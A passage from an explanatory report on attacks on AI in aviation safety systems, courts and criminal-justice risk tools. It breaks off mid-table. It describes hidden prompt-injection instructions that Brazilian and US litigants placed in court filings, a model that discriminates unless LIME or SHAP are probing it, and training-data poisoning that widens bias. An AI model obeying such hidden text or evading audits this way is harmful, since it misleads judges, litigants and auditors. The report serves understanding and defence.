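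All the attacks changed digital images rather than a physical runway, and no aircraft or simulator flew using the model's estimates. The study therefore measured only the model's errors, and its average does not show whether an aircraft would have landed safely. An attacker would need access to the aircraft's camera or computer to change the pixels in flight. Physical changes to a runway would have to work from several kilometres away and escape the notice of airport staff.

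A test with a complete landing system would give stronger evidence. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, used such a set-up to search for accidental failures. They connected a camera-based runway estimator to a controller that flew a Beechcraft Baron, a small twin-engined aircraft, in the X-Plane flight simulator. A program then searched for conditions in which the aircraft would fail to meet the requirements for a safe landing. The same set-up could test whether a deliberate attack on the camera image would cause a bad landing or the controller would correct the error.

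### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, can command turns as well as climbs and descents. The table for these turns takes up more than two gigabytes even after heavy reduction, but a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in less than three megabytes.

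Each network has 300 artificial neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. The network outputs one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

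In 2017, researchers used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about a neural network. One statement was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the output is always a strong right turn. Reluplex searches for an input that fits the description but produces a different output. If it shows that none exists, the statement holds for every input that fits the description, including untested ones.

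The search is difficult because each neuron can be active or inactive. For any fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is a linear function that standard methods can analyse. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by fixing a neuron's state only when the search can't continue otherwise. Even so, one proof about a single network took about 50 hours.

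The researchers checked ten properties, and six held on every network they tested. A seventh held on 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on four others. An eighth failed on 35 networks, in a way that the developers considered acceptable. The program also ran out of time on the ninth. On the tenth, it found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming an error that had also appeared in simulations.

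They also tested one network for adversarial examples in five situations. In three of them, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 in the network's inputs could alter the advisory. In the other two, it found changes of up to 0.05 that altered the advisory, but proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. These proofs are much stronger evidence than a failed attack, because they also rule out success by a better attacker. But each proof covers only one situation and one limit on the size of the changes.

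These proofs also concern single outputs. In flight, the system takes new measurements every second and may change its advisory, so a series of turns that each seem reasonable can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from situations in which the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks would have commanded the turns that led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases manageable, then checked any possible starting point they reached on the original system without rounding.

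The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, under ideal assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. In one case, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back. Under narrower conditions, with the unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method proved that the rounded version of the system avoided every near-collision.

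Random testing would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran repeated batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, only about one encounter in 21 million was a near-collision. An attacker can search for the bad encounters instead, as Bak and Tran did. They also note that the system can clearly be unsafe if the other aircraft is faster and its pilot manoeuvres to cause a collision, a case their assumptions exclude.

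The networks were prototypes, and the standard version of ACAS X uses the table, so these near-collisions are not evidence of a flaw in the system approved for airliners. Christensen and colleagues studied a method called a Safety Net for making such networks acceptable. They compared a network's output with the correct table entry at every point of a grid and, wherever the network was wrong, stored the correct entry in a small second table. The system checks the second table first and runs the network only if there is no entry. In the best designs, the network alone got at least 97 percent of the entries right. The method made a simplified horizontal system almost 1,000 times smaller while still matching the original table at every grid point.

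This kind of check is feasible because the system has only a few inputs, unlike a model that processes photographs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact proofs like those on ACAS Xu at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of modern image models. Other methods can prove narrower statements about larger networks. Verification programs are still tested on the original ten properties, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) turns into 186 cases.

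Neither a proof about the network nor a Safety Net protects against false measurements. If an attacker makes the aircraft's equipment report a plane that isn't there, the system can issue the advisory that would be correct if the plane were real.

### False signals

An evasion attack exploits how a particular model makes decisions. False radio signals can deceive any receiver that accepts them, whether the result is used by a neural network, a table or hand-written rules. On 21 January 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency disclosed flaws in TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system (CISA, 2025). TCAS contains no learned model, so these flaws expose it to false signals rather than evasion attacks.

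CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* describes two flaws. The first lets an attacker transmit signals that make false aircraft appear on a pilot's display and may trigger unnecessary resolution advisories. TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft and calculates each one's distance from the time its reply takes. Each microsecond of extra delay adds about 150 metres, so a forged reply that arrives late would make the false aircraft seem far away. The researchers who reported the flaw used software-defined radios and a processing system with very little delay.

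The second flaw affects aircraft with older transponders, the devices that answer these queries. An attacker can impersonate a ground station and set TCAS to its lowest sensitivity, which turns off resolution advisories. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow the advisories. In a dangerous encounter between two equipped aircraft, turning off the advisories on one could therefore make a collision roughly eight times as likely. Such encounters are rare, and controllers would normally have separated the aircraft long before.

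Upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X removes the second flaw. CISA knew of no fix for the first. It judged that exploiting either flaw required very specific conditions and was unlikely outside a laboratory. It had received no reports of anyone exploiting them.

Satellite-navigation spoofing, by contrast, already happens outside the laboratory. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are weak, and most civil receivers can't verify their source, so a stronger transmitter can send false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Airline crews have regularly reported spoofing since 2023, especially near the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), a general review of attacks on vehicles and robots, separates spoofing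 from attacks on vision models and describes the methods for detecting and limiting it as relatively mature. These methods have not stopped spoofing from disrupting flights.

Many aircraft broadcast a position that they get from satellites. According to Katz and colleagues, a collision-avoidance system has to confirm that position with a transponder query before using it, so a false satellite position does not automatically deceive the system. To create a false aircraft, an attacker would also have to forge the reply, as the researchers did for the first TCAS flaw.

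Landing signals can be forged too. An instrument landing receiver compares radio signals from the ground to determine whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centre line. Researchers built a transmitter that kept adjusting its false signals as the aircraft moved, so the cockpit instrument showed a plausible approach. They tested it on aviation-grade receivers and simulated the landings, in which the automatic pilot touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres off target. Large airport runways are usually 45 or 60 metres wide, so the larger errors would put an aircraft beside the runway.

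A camera can provide a check on radio guidance, since a radio transmitter can't move the runway in the picture. This is one argument for vision-based landing, even though the vision model gives an attacker another model to target. If the landing system compared the camera's estimate with the radio guidance and warned the crew when they disagreed, an attacker would have to falsify both in the same direction at the same time. A system that relied on the camera alone would lose this benefit.

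## Have litigants attacked the AI that courts use?

Yes, in 2026 courts in Brazil and the United States punished lawyers and litigants for hiding instructions to AI in their filings. Hiding a sentence in a filing is easier than forging an aircraft's landing signals, which takes a transmitter and some skill. It requires only a word processor, and courts have to accept documents from people who want to win. So far, neither the courts nor the press have identified a decision that hidden text changed.

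### What the courts run

A regional labour court in southern Brazil developed Galileu, a generative AI system that the country's other labour courts then adopted. According to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*, Galileu helps judges and their staff analyse filings and prepare drafts. At Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, a system called STJ Logos helps staff analyse appeals and draft reports and decisions.

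Sagin's guide for lawyers in the state of Mato Grosso, *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, explains that a 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, allows judges to use AI only as an aid. The judge who signs a decision must review the AI's output critically and remains fully responsible for the decision.

By 2023, a national archive held about 3.6 billion court documents, all converted to plain text so that AI could use them. Mato Grosso's tool, LexIA, loads case files automatically and can switch between models from different companies. Models differ greatly in how easily hidden text misleads them, so an attack that fails against such a tool might work after it switches models.

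In Los Angeles County, half a dozen civil judges have access to Learned Hand, a commercial tool that the court is trying out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the tool summarises the parties' motions and drafts tentative rulings using samples of the judge's writing. The judge must review and edit a draft before adopting it, but no rule requires the judge to tell the parties about the tool.

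Reports differ on how far the trial has gone. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reports that it began in February and that Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The court told CalMatters that it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. The Los Angeles Times reports that judges are already using the tool in their work. Other courts have gone further. The Michigan Supreme Court, for example, uses Learned Hand to review applications for permission to appeal.

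Neither news organisation reports an attack on Learned Hand, but both describe a worry that would also apply to one. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, warned that a draft ruling could sway a judge who had not yet formed a view. In a hidden-text attack, the judge would still sign the decision, but would have started from a draft that one party had influenced.

### The Parauapebas judgment

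On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for a hidden sentence in a petition. Their client, a farm machinery operator, was suing an employer over unregistered work and claiming 842,500.87 Brazilian reais. The sentence, in white letters on a white background, was an instruction for any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not challenge its documents, whatever other commands the AI received.

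In a lawsuit, the defendant contests the petition, so the sentence, read literally, was meant for an AI tool that the employer's lawyer might use. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Júnior, thought it was meant either for such a tool or for the court's own AI, where it could have spoiled a draft judgment, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. The employer never answered the claim or came to the hearing, as Lerer recounts in *When Text Became a Weapon*, so there was no defence to weaken. The worker won part of the claim.

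The fine was about R$84,250, which is 10 percent of the value of the claim and roughly 52 times Brazil's monthly minimum wage. The two lawyers have to pay it jointly to the federal government. The judge did not fine the client because, he or she reasoned, drafting a petition is a lawyer's job and the client would have had no part in it.

The judge's punishment of the lawyers is probably the part of the judgment most open to challenge. Brazil's code of civil procedure generally leaves the punishment of lawyers to their professional body. The judge held that this rule protects lawyers who represent a client independently and does not cover sabotage of the court. Sagin considers the argument sound, but it narrows a rule that the code states in general terms. The professional body also punished both lawyers, suspending them for 30 days.

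The lawyers say they were trying to protect their client from the AI. One of them added that she worked in other areas of law and had not seen the case file before the judgment. In October, they were still contesting the fine, according to Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*.

Accounts differ on who found the text. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) follows the judgment most closely on this point. It says Galileu detected white text on a white background while processing the petition, and the court then changed the font colour to read it. TNOnline adds that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. Sagin instead says the court noticed something odd about the document's form. Veja says the judge found the instruction while using Galileu, and Lerer says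 a clerk changed the colour.

Most of these versions are consistent with each other if Galileu flagged the text, someone at the court made it visible, and the judge decided what to do about it. In that case, an automatic check caught one crude attempt, but that would not show how Galileu would have handled an instruction it failed to flag.

### More cases within weeks

Other Brazilian courts soon found hidden text too. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA*, describes a petition against a bank in São Paulo with hidden text instructing any AI agent to grant the claimant free legal aid and any urgent relief requested. The lawyer filed it in 2025, but the court did not notice the text until May 2026. The law firm said it was investigating and that many people worked on its filings.

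In Ibirité, in the state of Minas Gerais, a bank's lawyers discovered that a 20-page appeal contained a hidden request to summarise the case in favour of the claimant and against the bank. On 29 May, a judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that a court in Sousa, Paraíba, fined another lawyer a total of R$32,800, and that in June an appeal judge refused to suspend the fines.

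The STJ searched its own files, and its technical staff found petitions with hidden commands. On 20 May, the court ordered a police inquiry and an administrative investigation, according to the newspaper Correio Braziliense. It also decided to record such attempts in the case files. The court's president, Herman Benjamin, said that STJ Logos had been safe from the start because its developers had given it commands that block these tricks.

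That assurance is hard to accept in full. Such commands make injection less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. The court said its safeguards had neutralised the attempts, but it could only know this about the attempts it had found. In a technical note that July, CNJ (2026) was more cautious. It said the risk was inherent in models that process material from outsiders, including the parties' filings, and was no longer hypothetical.

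### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The first known American case came from Matthew Elliott, a litigant without a lawyer. He had sued New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025 over access to health records. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default", asking the court to rule against the company for failing to take a required step. The motion contained instructions in tiny, 3-point white type for any AI to agree with the filing and to treat an earlier ruling by the court's clerk as an error that needed correcting.

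White text is invisible on a printed page but still takes up space. The judge, Walter Spader, was reading the filings on paper and noticed unusual gaps, as Bush and Gray explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). He ordered Elliott to explain at a hearing.

According to the judgment quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, Elliott hid more text in another filing after an order specifically warned against doing so. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott submitted yet another filing, with a hidden greeting expressing hope that the reader couldn't see it and a hidden link to a video. The video was a scene from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, according to Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026).

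At the hearing, Elliott claimed to have been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some of the court's orders had contained only the word "DENIED", and Elliott wanted to know whether anyone was reading the filings. Elliott said that the instructions were meant for only one document and were copied into a second by mistake, and that the later messages were a joke. Spader did not find the explanation credible.

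Elliott later defended the audit to Koebler by arguing that it could end in only two ways. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI would read it and confirm that the court used one. The court used no AI, but a person discovered the text anyway. Elliott also left out the possibility that an AI would obey the instruction and nobody would notice. A harmless hidden phrase would have been enough to test whether software was reading the filings, but Elliott's text asked for a favourable result.

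Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side doesn't know about and can't answer. Courts forbid these because each party must be able to respond to whatever might influence the decision. Spader also likened it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in a visible sentence, and the company could have replied to it.

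As a sanction, Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office, but the lawsuit continues. Spader called the sanction the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. According to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, Elliott objected that light grey text could still appear on paper and end up in the court's scans. That is true, but an attentive reader could see grey text, and white text would disappear in printing.

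The hidden text did not affect the motion. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings* reports that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings and that Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He did use AI to prepare his decision. He had Google's Gemini translate the Parauapebas judgment, which he cited because he could find no American precedent, and he checked his legal authorities with an AI feature of the research service Westlaw.

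Koebler's publication, 404 Media, gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, according to The Insider. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, it answered that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they were a reason to doubt the filer's good faith. This was an informal test of one model, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. But the result suggests that Elliott's wording would not have fooled every chatbot.

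### Why both courts punished the attempt

The Parauapebas judge wrote that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whatever happened afterwards. Spader reached the same conclusion in Connecticut, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Both judges relied on the old duties of honesty and good faith that a party owes the court when it files a document. Someone who submits a forged receipt breaks the same duties even if the judge never looks at it.

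There is also a practical reason to punish failed attempts. The person who hides the text usually doesn't know what software will read it. If courts punished only successful attempts, the same act would be an offence in a court whose AI tool followed the hidden text and allowed in a court that reads on paper. Courts would also have to show that the text had changed something, which is the hardest part to prove, and a party could keep trying at no risk until an attempt worked.

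The effect still mattered for the size of the penalty in Brazil, where the law allowed a fine of up to 20 percent of the claim. According to Sagin, the judge chose half the maximum partly because the text had done no concrete harm. In Connecticut, persistence counted heavily against Elliott. Spader called it "stunning" that the hidden messages continued after the notice of the hearing.

### Why checking the output is not enough

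Connecticut adopted rules on AI in court filings two months before the Elliott decision. The rules address a different problem. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers cite them without checking. Anyone who signs a filing now confirms that they have independently verified the citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced for it.

Elliott could have obeyed this rule, and used only genuine citations in the visible motion, and still hidden the text. The rule requires people to check what an AI has written for them, but the hidden text was Elliott's own instruction to an AI that someone else might use. Spader therefore relied on the general duty of candour and on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. He also distinguished a recent Connecticut case about invented citations, because the lawyer in that case had been negligent, whereas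 Elliott had acted deliberately.

The person who reads the filing has a similar difficulty. Suppose hidden text makes a judge's AI tool summarise a motion without the strongest argument against it. The judge could check every citation in the summary, find that each is real and accurately reported, and still be misled by the omission. Learned Hand checks each sentence of a draft order against its sources, which can expose an invented precedent but could miss a one-sided selection of real ones.

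Spader warned that lawyers are exposed too, because an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report could carry hidden instructions into their own AI tools. A lawyer might then miss an argument and never find out why, and the client would have nobody obvious to blame but the lawyer.

### Brazil's highest courts

In September, two panels of the STJ dealt with hidden text on the same day, according to Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026). One found an instruction in a criminal appeal for AI to interpret the appeal in the defence's favour, and reported the matter to prosecutors and the bar association. The other fined a municipality 10 percent of the value of its claim because its lawyer's appeal contained a command in white text. The article promotes a company's detection tool, so its general warnings deserve some caution. If its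 account of the fine is right, the STJ made the client pay for its lawyer's hidden text, which the Parauapebas judge had refused to do.

The Supreme Court (STF), which decides constitutional questions, found its first case at about the same time. Its technology department discovered small white text in an appeal and alerted the office of the judge in charge, Cristiano Zanin, according to Veja's *Supremo descobre primeira tentativa de fraude com IA*. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, found two identical hidden passages, more than 400 words in all, that set out arguments for the appeal and suggested how it should end. The lawyer admitted hiding the text and took personal responsibility. He said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his client's point. Zanin, who said he did not use AI to analyse cases, fined him two months' minimum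 wage, or R$3,242.

A second STF case, which followed within days, concerned a defendant charged over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when rioters stormed the seats of Brazil's government. Bernardes reports in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (2026) that the court's security system found a hidden line in the header of a defence filing. On 30 September, the judge Alexandre de Moraes fined the lawyer R$5,000 and referred him to the bar association, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026).

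The line was an instruction to the AI to refuse all commands given to GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT. Unlike the other hidden texts, it contained no request for a favourable result. If it had worked, the tool would most likely have failed to process the document, which is a loss of availability more than of integrity. The court's technical staff classified it as a possible attempt to bypass security or override the system's instructions. Moraes treated it as an attack on the dignity of the court.

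The lawyer denied inserting the line and said that a colleague had given him the finished document to file. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reports that he has appealed. His explanation is possible, since a template or a colleague's draft can contain hidden text that the person filing it doesn't notice. Moraes rejected it, and if other judges do the same, lawyers will have to check their own documents for hidden text.

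### Forty filings in almost six million

The STJ later scanned almost 6 million filings for hidden commands. The scan flagged 116, and the court confirmed 40 of them. Bonin, in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026), gives the confirmed number as "at least 40". Taking 6 million as the total, the rates are:

flagged: 116 / 6,000,000 ≈ 0.0019 percent, or about 1 filing in 52,000

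confirmed: 40 / 6,000,000 ≈ 0.0007 percent, or 1 filing in 150,000

These rates are very low, but they only count what the scan could find. The court confirmed 34 percent of the flagged filings, which gives some idea of how often the scan raised a false alarm, but not of how many hidden commands it missed. If it caught half of them, there were about 80 in the files. If it caught one in ten, there were about 400, or 1 filing in 15,000. To estimate how many it missed, the court would have to plant test commands of different kinds and see how many the scan detected, or have people inspect a random sample. At rates this low, even a sample of 10,000 filings would probably contain no hidden commands.

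The rate may also have risen over time. Lawyers had little reason to write to a court's AI before they knew that courts were using one, so older filings in the scan would lower the average. The share of lawsuits with hidden text could also be higher than the share of filings, because one lawsuit can produce many filings.

RedeTV! reports that the same television programme found Brazilian courts had identified 83 cases in total, including some at the STJ and the STF. That figure appeared ten days before the report on the STJ scan, and it is unclear how far the two counts overlap. Neither figure measures how many attempts succeeded.

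### Has hidden text changed a decision?

Neither these courts nor the press has identified a decision that hidden text changed. The court in Parauapebas found the text before giving judgment. The Connecticut court did not use AI to review the filing, and Zanin said the same of his own work. The STJ said its system had blocked the attempts it found.

This record is only partly reassuring, because courts discovered these cases by finding the hidden text, not by noticing a suspicious decision. A model that followed a hidden instruction would normally produce an ordinary-looking draft with reasons and real citations. The judge would edit and sign it, and the losing party would see only the judge's reasoning. If the court didn't disclose its use of AI, that party might not know there was a tool to attack.

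Even after someone finds the hidden text, its effect is hard to establish. Suppose an AI tool recommends granting a certain kind of request in 60 of 100 cases, and hidden text raises this to 80. Of the 80 parties with a favourable recommendation, 60 would have received one anyway, and no one can tell from a single case whether the hidden text changed the recommendation. The São Paulo petition asked for free legal aid, which a judge might well have granted without the hidden text.

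An investigator could run the same filing through the tool many times, with and without the hidden text, and compare the drafts. This would require the same version of the model, the court's instructions to it and a record of any other material it had been given. If the drafts differed, the investigator would know that the text could influence the tool, but would still have to find out how much the judge had relied on the draft.

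This becomes harder with time, because the São Paulo text went unnoticed for months and a court may have changed its model by the time anyone looks. Sagin expects that a future audit of the national archive would easily find hidden text, since the archive stores every document in a searchable form. But plain text doesn't show whether a sentence was once invisible, so an auditor would have to search for phrases addressed to an AI. Hidden arguments like those in Zanin's case would be much harder to find, because they resemble what lawyers normally write.

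## Can risk scores and forensic software be manipulated?

Hidden text works only against software that reads prose. Criminal-justice agencies also use models that turn facts about a person into a score, compare faces, or look for signs of forgery. Researchers have manipulated such models in the laboratory. But in the clearest known case involving a risk tool in daily use, the government agency that ran the tool manipulated it.

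### How a risk score enters a decision

A recidivism risk score estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. COMPAS, one of the best-known American tools, gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. Its developer, Northpointe (2011), lists criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early juvenile delinquency as the main inputs to the general score. The violence score uses factors such as past violence, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest. Some of this information comes from the criminal file and some from an interview with the defendant.

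The score places a person in a group and does not predict what that individual will do. When New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked COMPAS on probation cases, the rearrest rate was 16.9 percent for low-risk cases, 32.7 percent for medium-risk cases and 53.8 percent for high-risk cases. Almost half of the high-risk group was not rearrested. The tool's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.71, which means that a random person who was rearrested would have a higher score than a random person who was not about 71 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5.

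In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges may use these scores in sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. Yet the report containing the scores warned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. Loomis objected that he could not check the method's accuracy because it was a trade secret. The Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits, and upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it.

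Some courts use a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, for decisions about release before trial. Chohlas-Wood's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* explains that a set of rules converts the tool's scores into recommended conditions of release, which judges can disregard. Elsewhere, a score can be binding. Dir.bg's *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI* describes a blind 70-year-old wheelchair user in a Louisiana prison whose "moderate risk" rating automatically barred him from applying for early release.

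Use of these tools is growing. Michigan planned to start piloting software in several men's prisons in December 2026. The software predicts violence and helps assign prisoners to security levels. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the US Justice Department's 2025 list of its AI systems includes PATTERN, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending.

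### Who could change a score?

A defendant could lie in the interview, but COMPAS has two checks for this. Its Lie Scale flags people who give extreme answers, such as claiming never to feel unhappy or angry. A second test compares 37 pairs of closely related items and flags the 5 percent of people whose answers look most random. Someone who lied moderately and consistently might pass both, but lying would not change their criminal record. Such lies could also mislead a human interviewer, so they do not exploit a weakness specific to machine learning.

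An official could change one person's score by entering a false number of earlier arrests, but a defence lawyer who saw the inputs could compare them with the file. The official might not need to falsify anything, because Northpointe tells staff they may override the recommended level of supervision when they think the computed risk is wrong.

Someone who could alter the records used to train a model might change the scores of everyone assessed afterwards, but only if the developer trains or retrains the model on the altered records. The supplier, or the agency that runs the tool, has the most control because it can change the software directly.

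Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains migrants, uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to detain. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, in 2017 ICE removed the program's option to recommend release. The program then recommended detention for everyone, and an officer who wanted to release someone had to override it.

ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that an ICE spokesperson confirmed the removal but said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, a payment that lets a person leave detention while the case continues. The Intercept (2020) disputes this, citing government records that indicate the bond option had already been removed in 2015. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first study to make the tool's method public, puts the number of people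 ICE detained at more than 350,000 a year.

ICE operated the tool, so it could make this change without fooling a model. The change concerned immigration detention, not criminal sentencing. An outside researcher testing the program for adversarial examples would have missed the problem, but simply counting its recommendations would have revealed it.

### Hiding a discriminatory model from an auditor

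A dishonest supplier might want to hide how a model reaches its scores. Auditors often can't inspect a commercial model, so they may use explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP. These tools run many altered copies of a person's record through the model and use the changes in its predictions to estimate how much each detail, such as age or race, contributed to the original prediction.

LIME tests a model on altered copies of a person's record, and these are often unrealistic. It adds random noise to every detail, so a copy might show 2.7 previous offences. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used this flaw in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) to build a model that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly when an explanation tool examined it.

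They used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected for an investigation of COMPAS. They first wrote an openly racist rule, f, that predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. They then wrote a harmless rule, ψ, that used only one or two invented details unrelated to race. Finally, they trained a detector to distinguish real records from the kind of altered copies that LIME or SHAP would make. The complete model, e, worked as follows:

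e(x) = f(x) if the record x looks real

e(x) = ψ(x) if the record x looks artificial

The researchers built the model with 90 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. With one invented detail, LIME ranked that detail, instead of race, as the most important factor in every test case. The attack worked less often against SHAP, removing race from first place in 84 percent of cases with one invented detail and 67 percent with two. The version designed against LIME still made the same predictions as the racist rule for every real test record, and the version designed against SHAP did so for 91 percent.

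The attack's success depends on the detector's accuracy. It worked very well against LIME once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.8. SHAP began to give misleading explanations at about 0.45, but the effect grew more gradually. The attacker also has to know which tool the auditor will use, because models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

An auditor could have caught this model without any explanation tool by comparing its predictions for real defendants by race. The comparison would have shown that the model rated almost all African Americans high risk and almost everyone else low risk. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on explanations alone, but not evidence that discrimination this crude would go undetected in a full audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites related work proving that a supplier can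 disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, provided the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) confirmed the weakness in *SHLIME* by repeating the attack on the same data, with nearly identical results. As a possible remedy, they multiplied the LIME and SHAP values for each detail. This combination detected the bias more reliably than either tool alone, but they tested it only against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair test would need an attack designed for the combination.

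An attacker who controls the reported scores could also falsify comparisons between groups. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, ranked people by score and repeatedly swapped the identities of neighbours from different groups. The list of scores stayed the same, but some now belonged to different people. In a diabetes dataset, one setting of the attack reduced the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions from 47 percentage points to 4, and SHAP no longer gave noticeable weight to gender.

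The method was less reliable on a credit dataset, where the original gap was only 6 points and five of the six settings widened it. Khan and Khan did not test criminal-justice data. An auditor who could score the same people with the original model would also notice that their scores did not match the report.

### Making a model less fair through its training data

Data poisoning can widen the differences between groups without any change to the model's code. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, measured these differences with a ratio:

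D = (share of the disadvantaged group with a favourable prediction) / (share of the advantaged group with one)

If 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other get a favourable prediction, D is 0.67. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a value below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The attacker wants to lower D without making the model so inaccurate that someone notices. Solans and colleagues took a real record and reversed its label, for example from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". They added it to the training data, trained the model and measured the effect on a separate set of people. They then used a gradient to work out how to change the false record to increase the harm, and repeated the process while keeping each value within its normal range. This takes more computation than an evasion attack, because every change to the record also changes the trained model.

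They tested the method on 6,167 people from the Broward County data. With white-box access, unfairness grew steadily as they added false records, while accuracy fell only modestly. A black-box version, designed on a substitute model, also worked at first. Once false records exceeded about 20 percent, its effects became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell sharply, which would make the attack easier to detect. The attack transferred well to several other types of model, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which classify people through series of yes-or-no questions.

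Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) introduced two further methods in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, using gender to define the groups. Their "influence attack" also follows a gradient, but lets the attacker choose how much to damage fairness and how much to damage accuracy. It damaged fairness more than any other attack they compared.

Their "anchoring attack" needs no gradient. The attacker picks a member of the disadvantaged group with a favourable label and adds near-copies of that person with the unfavourable label. The attacker does the opposite for the advantaged group. The model then learns to treat similar people differently according to their group.

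Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, later compared the anchoring attacks with a stronger method of their own. It finds people whose predicted outcome does not yet match the one the attacker wants to link to their group, and adds copies of them labelled with that outcome. The table gives the results on the Broward County data when the attacker added as many false records as there were real ones. "Gap" is the change in the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, and all figures are in percentage points.

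| Type of model | Random anchoring: gap | Random anchoring: accuracy | Chan and Tong: gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
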